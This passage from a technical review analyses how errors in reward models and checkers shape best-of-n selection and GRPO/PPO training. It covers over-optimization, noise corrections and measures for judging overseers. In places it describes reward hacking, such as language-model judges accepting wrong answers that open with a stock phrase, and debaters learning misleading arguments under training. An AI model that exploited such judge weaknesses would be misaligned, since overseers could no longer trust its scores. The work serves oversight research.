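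As in best-of-n, selecting by score favours outputs whose scores contain large errors, but here it does so at both the top and bottom of the ranking. Xiong and colleagues note that several RLHF methods keep only the top- and bottom-ranked responses to reduce noise in comparisons. This can work when a wide gap in scores usually reflects a real difference in quality, but an overseer that occasionally makes large errors would put many of those errors into the training pairs. This doesn't establish how much damage random mistakes do over a whole training run.

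Pruning doesn't reduce the overseer's work either, because CPPO and PODS need a score for every output before they can drop any. They save work only in the updates.

### What a test on graded work would need

Most of these experiments used maths problems with a definite answer, and any intermediate scores came mainly from points for formatting. They provide little evidence about essays or medical advice, where most outputs may be partly good. Xu and colleagues warn that open-ended dialogue may behave differently.

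Some evidence also suggests that pass/fail scores miss useful reasoning in failed responses. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) describes fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate 19,000 responses with wrong final answers. The model improved substantially, though it scored 5 to 10 percent lower than one that imitated correct responses. The wrong responses evidently contained a good deal of sound reasoning. But the model was imitating long worked solutions from another model, so the result doesn't show what GRPO would do with the same responses.

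*How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025) found that plausible wrong answers influenced learning more than other wrong answers did. Its experiments used multiple-choice questions and a different training method, but the finding still gives some reason to doubt Lin and colleagues' view that partly correct outputs are mostly noise. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) builds on the finding by training a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning. If an overseer gives a near-miss a middling score, a pruning method could drop one of the more useful examples.

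A proper test would use graded scores and a second, better overseer to stand in for true quality. Before removing any outputs, experimenters would add errors of the same size to the first overseer's scores for outputs that are truly good, middling or poor. They would then train one policy on whole groups, another on groups without the outputs the first overseer ranks in the middle, and a third on groups without the truly middling ones. Comparing whole-group runs with and without the added errors would show whether mistakes about middling outputs matter. The difference between the two pruned runs would show how much harm comes from dropping the wrong outputs.

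Every run would need the same number of prompts and updates and the same rule for computing the baseline, because differences in these could easily hide the effect of the errors. Each condition would also need several runs, because many of the gaps in the existing experiments are only a point or two.

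## Random scoring errors: slower learning or a worse end point

Overseers make random errors as well as systematic ones. A judge model that scores the same answer twice may give it a 6 and then an 8. The effect on training depends on whether the error recurs when the policy writes something similar. If the overseer makes a fresh error at each scoring, an answer that scored too high once probably won't get the same boost again, but if the error is tied to the output itself, or to a feature such as a confident tone, it recurs every time and training can exploit it.

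*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* measured both kinds of error on travel plans for groups of people with conflicting wishes. Three judge models scored each plan five times unchanged, then scored 55 reworded or reordered versions with the same content. For medium and good plans serving eight people, the variance was 0.42 across repeated scores of the same text and 1.10 across the reworded versions. One judge, Gemini-3-Flash with its randomness switched off, always gave the same text the same score, but it raised one plan's score from 3.5 to 5.5 when the text discussed the travellers in a different order. A developer who tested this judge only by repeating the scoring would have found no errors. Averaging repeated scores would not correct such errors either, since it removes only those that change from one scoring to the next.

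### Why redrawn errors cancel

Suppose the proxy score is true quality q plus an error ξ, and that the overseer redraws ξ at each scoring, with an average of zero for every output. The expected policy-gradient update is then the same as with a perfect overseer:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q+\xi-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(q-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

Here b is the baseline. The error drops out because it averages zero for each output separately, so it doesn't matter where in the ranking errors occur or are largest. Errors in GRPO's group mean also cancel on average.

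The same errors do bias best-of-n selection, because it favors outputs whose scores are too high by chance, and nobody rescores the one it picks. In training, an output that gets too much credit in one batch is as likely to get too little in the next.

Random scoring errors make the update noisier. An error adds more variance the larger it is and the more often the policy produces the affected output. If the errors vary as much as true quality does, the variance of the update roughly doubles, so the developer needs about twice as many outputs for an equally precise step.

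GRPO divides by the spread of the group's scores, so random errors don't cancel exactly. Noise widens that spread, which shrinks the advantages. If the noise is as large as the true differences between outputs, the divisor grows by a factor of about √2 and the useful signal falls to about 71 percent of its original size.

### How often noise reverses an advantage

A noisy score can make training discourage an output that it should encourage. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* derives the chance of this for GRPO. An output's observed distance from the group mean is its true distance d, plus its own error, minus the group's average error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the combined error in a group of G has variance

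$$\Big(1-\frac1G\Big)^2\sigma^2+\frac{G-1}{G^2}\,\sigma^2=\sigma^2\Big(1-\frac1G\Big)$$

so the advantage has the wrong sign with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|d|}{\sigma\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The table applies this to the eight answers with true scores from 8 down to 1, with noise as large as their standard deviation of 2.29. The last column gives each answer's share of the improvement in the earlier one-step calculation.

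| True score | Distance from mean, in standard deviations | Chance of the wrong sign | Share of the improvement, per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or 1 | 1.53 | 5% | 29% |
| 7 or 2 | 1.09 | 12% | 15% |
| 6 or 3 | 0.65 | 24% | 5% |
| 5 or 4 | 0.22 | 41% | 0.6% |

For an answer exactly one standard deviation from the mean, the chance is 14 percent.

Counting wrong signs overstates the harm from random noise. On average, 1.6 of the eight advantages have the wrong sign, but about half of these belong to the two middle answers, which together contribute only 1.2 percent of the improvement. The step as a whole lowers true quality in only about one group in 400. Reversed signs also add no harm beyond that of the noise itself, because the errors that reverse an answer's advantage in some groups are balanced by errors that exaggerate it in others.

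*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* calls its estimates a best case because real judges have systematic biases and many outputs lie close to the group mean. It also lists correlated errors as a reason to expect worse results, but errors shared by all the outputs cancel in GRPO. Correlated errors do harm when they affect only some of the outputs, for example when a judge overrates all the long answers in a group.

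### Pass/fail scores: direction and speed

With pass/fail scores, errors can't average zero for each output, because a checker can only underrate a correct output and only overrate a wrong one. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask whether such errors merely slow GRPO down or change where it ends up. They describe a checker by its true-positive rate (TPR), the share of correct outputs that it passes, and its false-positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong outputs that it passes. The difference between the two is

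$$J=\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}$$

J is the average score of a correct output (TPR) minus the average score of a wrong one (FPR). It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that passes right and wrong outputs equally often.

Let p be the share of the policy's outputs to a prompt that are wrong. In the simplest version of the analysis, with one kind of correct output and one kind of wrong output, p changes during training at the rate

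$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2$$

where η is the step size and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the scores. As long as the policy writes both kinds of output, every other term is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is positive, wrong outputs die out, however poor the checker. If J is negative, they take over. The size of J affects only the speed, and Rad and colleagues estimate that a checker with a J of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one.

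The difference in speed can grow large late in training. The share of wrong outputs eventually falls with the inverse square of the number of steps if the checker never rejects a correct output, but only in inverse proportion to the number of steps if it sometimes does. With such rejections, reducing the share tenfold takes ten times as many steps instead of about three times as many. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore end up with a noticeably worse model even if the theoretical end point is the same.

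Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. They used about 10,000 problems and GRPO with groups of eight and no KL penalty. They trained for 1,410 steps, randomly flipping the unit-test results independently for each output. The table shows the share of 594 new problems that the model solved on the first attempt, averaged over five runs. The untrained model solved 12.8 percent.

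| J | Wrong programs passed | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The results support the claim about direction. Every checker with a positive J improved the model, the uninformative one barely changed it, and the slightly misleading one nearly destroyed it. The collapse was much faster than expected from a J of −0.1. Rad and colleagues suggest this is partly because a failing model may write longer programs that exceed the length limit and automatically score zero, which lowers J further.

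The claim that noise affects only speed remains untested. The models with noisier checkers were still behind when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues take no position on where the curves would have ended.

The two checkers with a J of 0.3 also gave different results. Passing wrong programs did more harm than rejecting correct ones. Rad and colleagues relate this to their late-training rates, but those favour the checker that never rejects a correct program, which did worse. The division by σ(p) is a better explanation. Early on, few programs pass the checker that rejects 70 percent of correct ones, so the scores have a small spread and each pass gets a large advantage. At the untrained model's accuracy, J/σ(p) is about 1.6 for this checker and 0.7 for the other. (In groups of only eight, the real difference is smaller.)

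### When the same error keeps coming back

Suppose a policy answers a question correctly 20 percent of the time, and a checker passes 80 percent of correct outputs and 30 percent of wrong ones. Out of 100 outputs, 16 correct and 24 wrong ones pass, so 40 percent of the passing outputs are correct. Best-of-n selection raises accuracy to 28 percent at n = 2 and 39 percent at n = 8, then levels off at 40 percent. It makes no difference whether the errors are fixed or redrawn, since the checker scores each output only once.

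The difference is decisive in training. The simplest form of training fine-tunes the policy to imitate the outputs that pass, then repeats this with the new policy. The table assumes perfect imitation.

| Rounds of training | Correct, errors fixed to outputs | Correct, errors redrawn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 40% | 64% |
| 3 | 40% | 83% |
| 4 | 40% | 93% |

With fixed errors, everything the policy writes after the first round passes, so the checker's scores can't improve it further. With redrawn errors, many of the wrong outputs that passed in one round fail in the next, and each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7.

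GRPO reaches the same point more gradually. With the starting policy, the average score is 0.4. Before any division by the spread, a correct output therefore has an average advantage of +0.4 and a wrong one −0.1. When 90 percent of outputs are correct, these averages are +0.05 and −0.45, so the policy can still improve when errors are redrawn.

With fixed errors and a KL penalty close to zero, the optimal policy produces only passing outputs, in the same relative proportions as the reference policy, so accuracy levels off at 40 percent. The result is less predictable with no penalty. Rad and colleagues show that when several kinds of output earn the same reward, GRPO tends to concentrate on whichever was most common at the start. If the most common passing answer were wrong, the policy could eventually give that answer nearly every time.

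Fixed errors therefore matter at the top of the overseer's ranking, as the exponential weights imply. The top here consists of all the outputs that pass, which were 40 percent of what the policy originally produced.

### What a KL penalty changes

*Noise-corrected GRPO* proves that when a checker makes random errors, GRPO with a KL penalty converges to a strictly lower accuracy than it would with a perfect checker. This seems to contradict the idea that redrawn errors affect only the speed of learning. The policy still ends up better than the reference policy, provided J is positive.

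The penalty explains the difference. Without it, even a weak preference for correct outputs keeps moving the policy in the same direction. The penalty pulls the policy back toward the reference policy, and the policy stops changing once that pull balances the effect of the scores. A weaker signal therefore leaves the policy closer to the reference policy. When Rad and colleagues add a penalty to their equation, they also find an end point between the reference policy and perfect accuracy.

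Redrawn errors reduce the average score gap between correct and wrong outputs from 1 to J. If the objective doesn't divide by the spread, the optimal policy therefore multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(J/β) instead of exp(1/β). A checker with a J of 0.5 then has the same end point as a perfect checker with twice the penalty. The table gives the share of correct answers at the end point for the policy that starts at 20 percent.

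| β | Perfect checker | Errors redrawn | Errors fixed to outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 29% | 28% |
| 0.25 | 93% | 65% | 39% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 97% | 40% |

Under the strong penalty, the two kinds of error do almost the same damage, because the result depends mainly on the covariance between score and correctness, which is the same for both. As the penalty weakens, the harm from redrawn errors disappears, but fixed errors leave the policy stuck at 40 percent.

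This also limits what the theorem can explain. *Noise-corrected GRPO* uses a β of 0.01 in its experiments. With a penalty that weak, even a checker with a J of only 0.1 would eventually take this policy to 99.98 percent. But in the experiments, training with such a checker reduced a 0.6-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school maths from 74.3 to 48.4 percent. That run mostly used the version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the spread, and it lasted ten passes through the data, so slow and noisy learning is a more likely cause than a worse end point.

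When scores are graded, redrawn errors that average zero don't change the exponential optimum, because they don't change any output's expected score. But they do change the end point of GRPO with division by the spread, and this is the clearest way that errors outside the top matter under a KL penalty. In the eight-answer example, suppose the overseer scores the best four answers perfectly but makes random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points on the worst four. The typical spread of the group's scores rises from 2.29 to about 3.03, so the best answer's advantage falls from 1.53 to about 1.15. This weakens the signal as much as raising β by about a third would.

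Noise in the poor answers' scores holds back the good answers for as long as poor answers appear in the groups. The policy eventually stops writing poor answers if the penalty is weak, but keeps writing them if it is strong.

### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows how often a checker errs can compensate for it. The simplest correction replaces each score s with

$$\frac{s-\mathrm{FPR}}{J}$$

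For the checker in the example, the correction changes a pass to 1.4 and a fail to −0.6. Correct outputs then average 1 and wrong ones 0, as they would with a perfect checker. Ordinary GRPO undoes the correction, because subtracting the group mean and dividing by the spread gives the same advantages as before. *Noise-corrected GRPO* therefore either leaves out the division or divides by an estimate of the noise-free spread.

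In synthetic tests, its correction recovered part of the lost accuracy, in one case raising it from 48.4 to 56.3 percent. With real reward models, the largest gain was from 52.5 to 59.2 percent, for a 1-billion-parameter model on school maths. The reward model in that case passed only 2 percent of wrong answers but rejected 39 percent of correct ones. Gains on coding problems were 1.5 points or less.

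The correction can't identify which outputs the checker misjudged. In the version that doesn't divide by the spread, it multiplies all the advantages by 1/J, which weakens the KL penalty relative to the scores. It is therefore surprising that the corrected model reached 71.0 percent in one synthetic test, compared with 65.7 percent with perfect scores. The paper suggests that the correction acts as regularization. It reports only one random seed, so chance could also explain some of the gain.

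*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a second method that requires knowing only the share of correct outputs that the checker rejects. If this share is 20 percent, a pass gets a weight of +0.2 and a fail gets −0.8. The weights then average zero for correct outputs and −J for wrong ones, which is −0.5 in the example. On average, this trains the policy only to avoid wrong outputs, much like the failure-only training that Zhu and colleagues tested.

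To estimate the rejection rate, a small language model rechecks a sample of the answers that a rule-based maths checker has rejected. Across four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, this raised average accuracy on six maths benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule-based checker alone. Using a language model's verdicts directly as scores worked worse than the rule-based checker on all four models, and one fell from 12.6 percent before training to 8.7 percent after. The reason may be that the language model's errors were tied to a feature the trained models could learn. Cai and colleagues cite tests in which language-model checkers accepted 35 to 67 percent of wrong answers that opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step.

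Another experiment tested errors that were consistent for each output. A hash of the question's source, the reference answer and the policy's solution determined whether to flip each verdict, so the same solution to a problem always got the same verdict. The checker passed 20 percent of wrong answers, and rejected 5 percent of correct answers in standard formats and 45 percent of those in awkward formats. Training without a correction lowered average accuracy from 20.3 to 17.6 percent, while training with each of the two corrections raised it to 31.2 and 31.9 percent.

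Neither theory predicts the drop. J was positive for both groups of formats, and the ceiling that fixed errors impose would still be above the starting accuracy. The corrections worked even though they don't look at individual outputs and so couldn't have removed errors fixed to them. The likely explanation is that long solutions almost never repeat word for word. Each new solution gets a new hash, so these errors affect the policy in nearly the same way as redrawn ones. The policy can't learn which solutions have a favourable hash, but it can learn to open with a phrase that raises the checker's score.

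## Which measure of an overseer predicts the trained model

The only direct test of an overseer is to train a policy on its scores and see how good the policy becomes. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls this prohibitively expensive, because every candidate overseer would need its own training run. Developers therefore usually compare overseers on a fixed set of graded outputs. Several measures can summarize this comparison, and they emphasize different parts of the ranking.

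### What each measure counts

Pairwise accuracy counts every pair of outputs equally, so it reflects the whole ranking. Best-of-k accuracy is the share of prompts for which the overseer gives its highest score to the best of k outputs. Like best-of-n selection, it ignores how the overseer orders the other outputs. With a small k, it doesn't test the very top of the ranking, because the best of four random outputs comes from the top tenth only 34 percent of the time.

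*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) uses a graded version of best-of-k. It divides the quality gained by taking the overseer's pick instead of a random output by the most that any pick could have gained. In the chest-pain example, the overseer picks A, which has a true quality of 1, while the average is 5.5 and the best answer is worth 10. The score is (1 − 5.5) / (10 − 5.5) = −1, which means the pick loses as much quality as the best pick would have gained.

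Rank correlation compares two complete orderings. Without ties, Kendall's version is twice the pairwise accuracy minus one, so it adds no information. Spearman's version penalizes large mistakes more heavily. For the eight answers with true scores from 8 down to 1, swapping two answers d places apart lowers Spearman's correlation by d²/42 and reduces the improvement from one GRPO step by the same fraction. These reductions match because, in that simplified calculation, the improvement is proportional to the ordinary correlation between proxy score and true quality.

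The correlation has to be measured among outputs to the same prompt. Suppose an overseer can tell easy prompts from hard ones but gives the same score to every answer to a prompt. If true quality varies as much between prompts as within them, the correlation between its scores and true quality over all answers is 0.71. But the overseer is useless for best-of-n and GRPO, because both compare answers to the same prompt.

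Score variance is the spread of an overseer's scores across the policy's outputs to a prompt, regardless of the outputs' true quality. Razin and colleagues found that training is slow when all of those outputs get nearly the same score.

Harm-aware accuracy, which Shang and colleagues propose, leaves out some mistakes that policy-gradient training should tolerate. Each test example has a preferred output y⁺ and one or more worse outputs y₁⁻ to y_K⁻. The measure is the share of examples that satisfy

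$$\max_k s(y_k^-)\;<\;\max\{\,s(y^+),\ \bar{s}\,\}$$

where s is the proxy score and s̄ is the average proxy score of the policy's own outputs to that prompt. Ordinary accuracy is the same without s̄. The reason for the change is that an output scoring below the average has a negative advantage, so training generally makes it less likely even if it outranks a better one.

In the chest-pain example, harm-aware accuracy is 8 out of 15 pairs, compared with 7 out of 15 for ordinary accuracy. The difference is one error, the ranking of D above E, which harm-aware accuracy doesn't count because D's score of 5 is below the average of 6. Correcting that error turned best-of-2 selection from harmful to useful, so harm-aware accuracy is unsuitable for judging an overseer that will only select. Ignoring the error is questionable even for training, because E is the best answer and the update pushes it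 down. Shang and colleagues' theory makes an exception for the best output, but harm-aware accuracy can't include that exception because it uses only preferences between outputs.

The table gives these measures for the three faulty overseers from the earlier calculations. The last two rows repeat the true quality of the policy that KL-penalised training would reach with each overseer.

| | Right on the top tenth, reversed below | Top tenth reversed, right below | Worst 1% on top, otherwise right |
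|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 19% | 99% | 98% |
| Best-of-4 accuracy | 34% | 95% | 96% |
| Spearman correlation | −0.46 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Harm-aware accuracy | 44% | 99% | 98% |
| Accuracy on pairs from the truly best tenth | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Average true quality of the 1% it scores highest | 0.995 | 0.905 | 0.005 |
| Trained policy, β = 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Trained policy, β = 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.60 |

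With light training (β = 0.2), pairwise accuracy, Spearman correlation and harm-aware accuracy all rank the overseers correctly, and best-of-4 accuracy fails only on the order of the two good ones. With heavy training (β = 0.02), all four measures rank the best overseer last. Accuracy on the truly best tenth of outputs is perfect for both the best and the worst overseer for heavy training. The quality of the overseer's own top 1 percent ranks the overseers correctly for heavy training but incorrectly for light training. Score variance is the same for all three overseers, so it can't distinguish them.

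### Best-of-n results are easier to predict than PPO results

Real overseers are rarely as lopsided as these, so the measures might still work in practice. The largest comparison is in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,865 prompts in six domains, including factuality, maths and safety. In five of the domains, the overseer must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25 percent. The sixth has questions with many equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. For these, the benchmark also checks whether the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the gaps among the right ones. This tests the sizes of the scores, which policy-gradient training uses but best-of-n doesn't.

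Malik and colleagues first used 113 reward models to choose among 16 outputs from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Across seven sets of test questions, the correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and its best-of-16 performance was 0.87. They also tried generating the outputs with stronger models, but then too many of the 16 answers were correct for the choice of reward model to matter much.

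They then trained the same model by PPO with 17 reward models and a β of 0.05. Before training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the policy's model family, with matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but trained on reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
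| From the policy's family, with different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| From Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The three reward models in the last row were the best of the 17 on the benchmark and in best-of-16 selection. PPO training against them improved the policy by at most 2.3 points, while training against the nine in the first row improved it by 5.4 to 6.6. Among those nine, the benchmark score made no visible difference to the policy's improvement, and the best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest score.

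Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.72, but most of it comes from a single reward model that scored 6.1 on the benchmark and ruined the policy. Among the other 16 reward models, the correlation falls to 0.21, while the correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 performance is 0.87. These figures would change with a different selection of reward models, since Malik and colleagues chose the 17 to cover contrasting cases. Still, they support the paper's advice to treat a good benchmark score as necessary but not sufficient for PPO.

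It isn't clear why the Llama-based reward models did so badly. Their rankings of the starting policy's outputs must have been reasonably good, because the best-of-16 test used outputs from that policy. The problem is probably something that selection doesn't test, such as the size of the score differences or the new kinds of output that the policy produces as it changes. The prompts may also have contributed, since PPO used different ones from the best-of-16 test. Malik and colleagues report each policy's best checkpoint (a copy saved during training), which would hide any later decline.

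Wen and colleagues found a smaller gap between best-of-n and PPO in a more controlled experiment. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same preference data, after randomly reversing a different share of the labels for each. They used each reward model in turn as the source of true quality and the other nine as overseers, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they divided the true quality gained by using the overseer's scores by the gain from using the true scores. Pairwise accuracy correlated with this ratio at 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO without a KL penalty.

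Accuracy would predict over-optimization well if independent random noise were the only fault. When true quality and noise both follow normal distributions, Wen and colleagues' equations reduce to

$$\text{real share of the apparent gain}=\sin^2\!\big(\pi(a-\tfrac12)\big)$$

where a is pairwise accuracy. With an accuracy of 75 percent, half of any gain in proxy score is real. The share is about a fifth at 65 percent and four fifths at 85 percent.

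The reward models didn't all follow this curve. Heavy selection hardly lowered true quality with any of the overseers when one reward model measured it, but lowered it with nearly all of them when another did, although some of the overseers had similar accuracy. Pairwise accuracy can't distinguish scattered errors from errors that rank bad outputs at the top.

### Accuracy at the top, middle and bottom

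Wen and colleagues also ran the most direct test of which part of the ranking matters. They divided the answers to each prompt into bands by true quality, built test sets that paired a better answer from one band with a worse answer from another, and checked which test sets best predicted the outcome.

The most predictive test sets paired middling answers with high-ranked ones for PPO and with low-ranked ones for best-of-n. The PPO result is some support for the top-focused view, but the useful skill there was telling good answers from middling ones, while Zhang and colleagues emphasize telling excellent answers from great ones.

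Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to PPO optimizing more aggressively. But their best-of-n selection used 1,280 answers per prompt, so nearly every selected answer comes from the 1 percent that the overseer scores highest. An error on a poor or middling answer can therefore affect selection only if it lifts that answer into the top 1 percent or pushes a better one out of it.

They also tested whether measures that concentrate on the top of the ranking predict the outcome better than measures of the whole ranking. The table shows each measure's Spearman correlation with the outcome. Every row except the last uses five answers per prompt.

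| Measure | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.664 | 0.680 |
| Kendall rank correlation | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| Share of the possible best-of-5 gain | 0.666 | 0.670 |
| True rank of the overseer's pick | 0.650 | 0.675 |
| Calibration error | 0.173 | 0.063 |
| Pairwise accuracy, two answers per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |

The first five measures are too close to tell apart, since each figure varied by 0.01 to 0.05 between samples of answers. Calibration error, which compares the size of score gaps with how often the overseer is right, predicted almost nothing. Checking only the overseer's pick was about as informative as checking the whole ranking.

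But this experiment couldn't easily have found a difference. Reversing labels at random makes a reward model worse throughout the ranking, so a model that ranks the top outputs poorly usually ranks the middle ones poorly too. All of the ranking measures mainly reflect how many labels were reversed. The same objection applies to the experiment with bands, because errors on a test set can predict the outcome well without causing it. In additional best-of-n experiments, Wen and colleagues instead varied the reward models' training data, and accuracy predicted the outcome much less well.

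The Spearman correlation between accuracy and the PPO outcome also varied with the strength of the KL penalty. It rose from 0.48 with no penalty to 0.67 with a β of 0.05, then fell slightly to 0.63 with a β of 0.1. A stronger penalty should make whole-ranking measures more predictive, because the outcome then depends on the covariance over all the policy's outputs. However, the Pearson correlations showed no trend, so the Spearman result is weak support for this prediction.

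Frick and colleagues' study has the advantage that people judged the trained models. Nine reward models each produced training data for a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and users of Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing models, cast 12,190 votes between the trained models. The study used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on fixed pairs of chosen and rejected answers without sampling new ones.

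Pairwise accuracy on people's past votes predicted the results best, with a correlation that reached 0.77 when accuracy was combined across types of prompt. A reward model's accuracy on its weakest types of prompt predicted the results slightly better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one domain. The evidence is thin, because with only nine reward models, a few changes in rank would alter the correlations considerably.

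Rank correlation had almost no predictive value in this study, where Frick and colleagues compared each reward model's ranking of 20 language models with people's ranking of them. A reward model can rank language models correctly on average while misjudging many individual answers. The result is therefore little evidence about rank correlation between answers to one prompt, which did as well as accuracy in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

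The success of pairwise accuracy is more surprising given how Frick and colleagues built the training pairs. For each prompt, the chosen answer was the highest-scoring of 16, and the rejected answer came from a randomly chosen rank. The rejected answer was therefore random however the overseer ordered the answers below the top one, so the training data depended on little except the overseer's top pick. Best-of-k measures should have suited this design well. Yet when Frick and colleagues tested the reward models on questions with definite answers, pairwise accuracy predicted people's votes better than the best-of-32 measures did. One possible reason is that best-of-32 results on such questions are a poor guide to which conversational answers people prefer.

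### Weak predictions under policy-gradient training

Shang and colleagues tested harm-aware accuracy with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that uses the average score of the other outputs in a group as each output's baseline. They trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, running each pairing three times. They used a separate reward model, ArmoRM, as the measure of true quality.

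Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true quality better than ordinary accuracy did. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also tended to sacrifice less of the possible gain than choosing by ordinary accuracy. This pattern held with a second set of prompts, with a different reward model as the measure of true quality, and with a GPT model as the judge. But every correlation was below 0.4, and some were negative. With only 13 reward models, chance often produces correlations that large, so the repeated pattern across settings is better evidence than any single correlation.

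Shang and colleagues also tried giving less weight to examples with outputs that the policy was unlikely to write. Errors on those examples should matter less, because the policy seldom samples such outputs, but the weighting didn't consistently improve predictions. They think rankings may be too coarse to predict training well, because a ranking omits how much better one output is than another.

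*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) makes the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones. Chen and colleagues used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older language model, to write long answers to factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. They took versions of each reward model from different stages of its training, so that accuracy on factuality, for example, ranged from 64 to 77 percent.

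The test of the trained policies was too weak to support this claim. The separate reward models that scored the policies had accuracies of 69.6 percent for relevance, 77.8 percent for factuality and 70.9 percent for completeness. These were less than two points above the accuracies of the best overseers in the experiment. A policy trained with one of those overseers could have improved in ways that their scores did not reflect.

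Chen and colleagues suggest that moderately accurate reward models encourage the policy to explore by giving more varied scores. Their results fit this explanation for relevance and completeness, where the best overseer gave more varied scores than the most accurate one, but not for factuality, where the best overseer gave less varied scores. Razin and colleagues proved that a less accurate overseer can be the better teacher, but Chen and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish that moderate accuracy is generally best.

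### Using best-of-n in place of training

Best-of-n is a tempting shortcut in scalable oversight research because it needs no training. In a debate experiment, for instance, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. To see what happens when the debaters get better at winning, a researcher could train them on the judge's verdicts. Sampling 16 arguments and showing the judge the one that a reward model rates most persuasive would take much less compute. Researchers could also use best-of-n instead of training when one model writes critiques to help a judge find flaws in another model's work.

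The results may not carry over to training. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, one of which ruined the policy. Across the other 16, the correlation between best-of-16 and PPO performance is only 0.18. The reward model with the highest best-of-16 performance was among the worst of all 17 for PPO. The two tests used somewhat different tasks, which probably accounts for part of the mismatch.

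The shortcut doesn't account for the amount of optimization. Frick and colleagues say that best-of-32 moves a model's outputs about as far from the reference policy as PPO does. But the KL divergence of best-of-32 is at most 2.5 nats, far below the roughly 10 in OpenAI's summarization runs, so it may not reveal faults that appear only under heavier training.

Best-of-n selection can also choose only from what the model already writes. If an untrained debater uses a misleading argument once in 100,000 attempts, a sample of 16 will almost never include it. Training can make the argument more common each time it succeeds, and can combine it with others. The judge then faces a debater that no longer resembles the one in the best-of-n experiment. Best-of-n also discards the scores of the losing arguments, which affect every PPO or GRPO update.

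Best-of-n can also make an overseer look worse than it would be in training, where scoring errors average out if they are redrawn each time the overseer scores an output. An oversight method that fails under best-of-n because of such errors might still train a good policy.

### What to report about an overseer

A single accuracy figure is not enough to predict the result of either selection or training. Reporting the average true quality of outputs in each part of the overseer's ranking would be more useful, because the earlier formulas multiply this average by the weight on each score rank. The figures in this example are invented.

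| Score rank | Share of the policy's outputs | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 50% | 0.30 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 40% | 0.60 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 9% | 0.80 |
| Above 0.99 | 1% | 0.40 |

Without selection, average quality is 0.47. If we treat quality as constant within each band, the best-of-n weights predict an average of 0.63 at n = 4, 0.70 at n = 16, 0.61 at n = 64 and 0.43 at n = 256. A developer could see from this that selection with this overseer raises average quality at n = 16 and lowers it at n = 256. For KL-penalised training, the exponential weights similarly predict 0.70 at β = 0.05 and 0.55 at β = 0.01.

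The evaluator can produce such a table with few expert grades by sampling each band separately. The overseer could score 2,500 outputs automatically, and experts could grade 25 from each band, or 100 in total. These samples may miss excellent outputs that the overseer underrates, like E in the chest-pain example. If 2 percent of the bottom half are excellent, a sample of 25 has a 60 percent chance of containing none of them, so experts may need to grade more outputs from that band.

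For policy-gradient training, the report should also include the covariance between proxy score and true quality among outputs for the same prompt. Its sign indicates whether further training in the same direction will raise or lower true quality. Unlike a ranking, it depends on the size of the scores, so it can reflect the damage from one exaggerated score. The evaluator can estimate it from the same 100 grades, weighting each band by its share of outputs. Scoring reworded copies of a few outputs would show whether the overseer's errors come from features a policy could learn to exploit.

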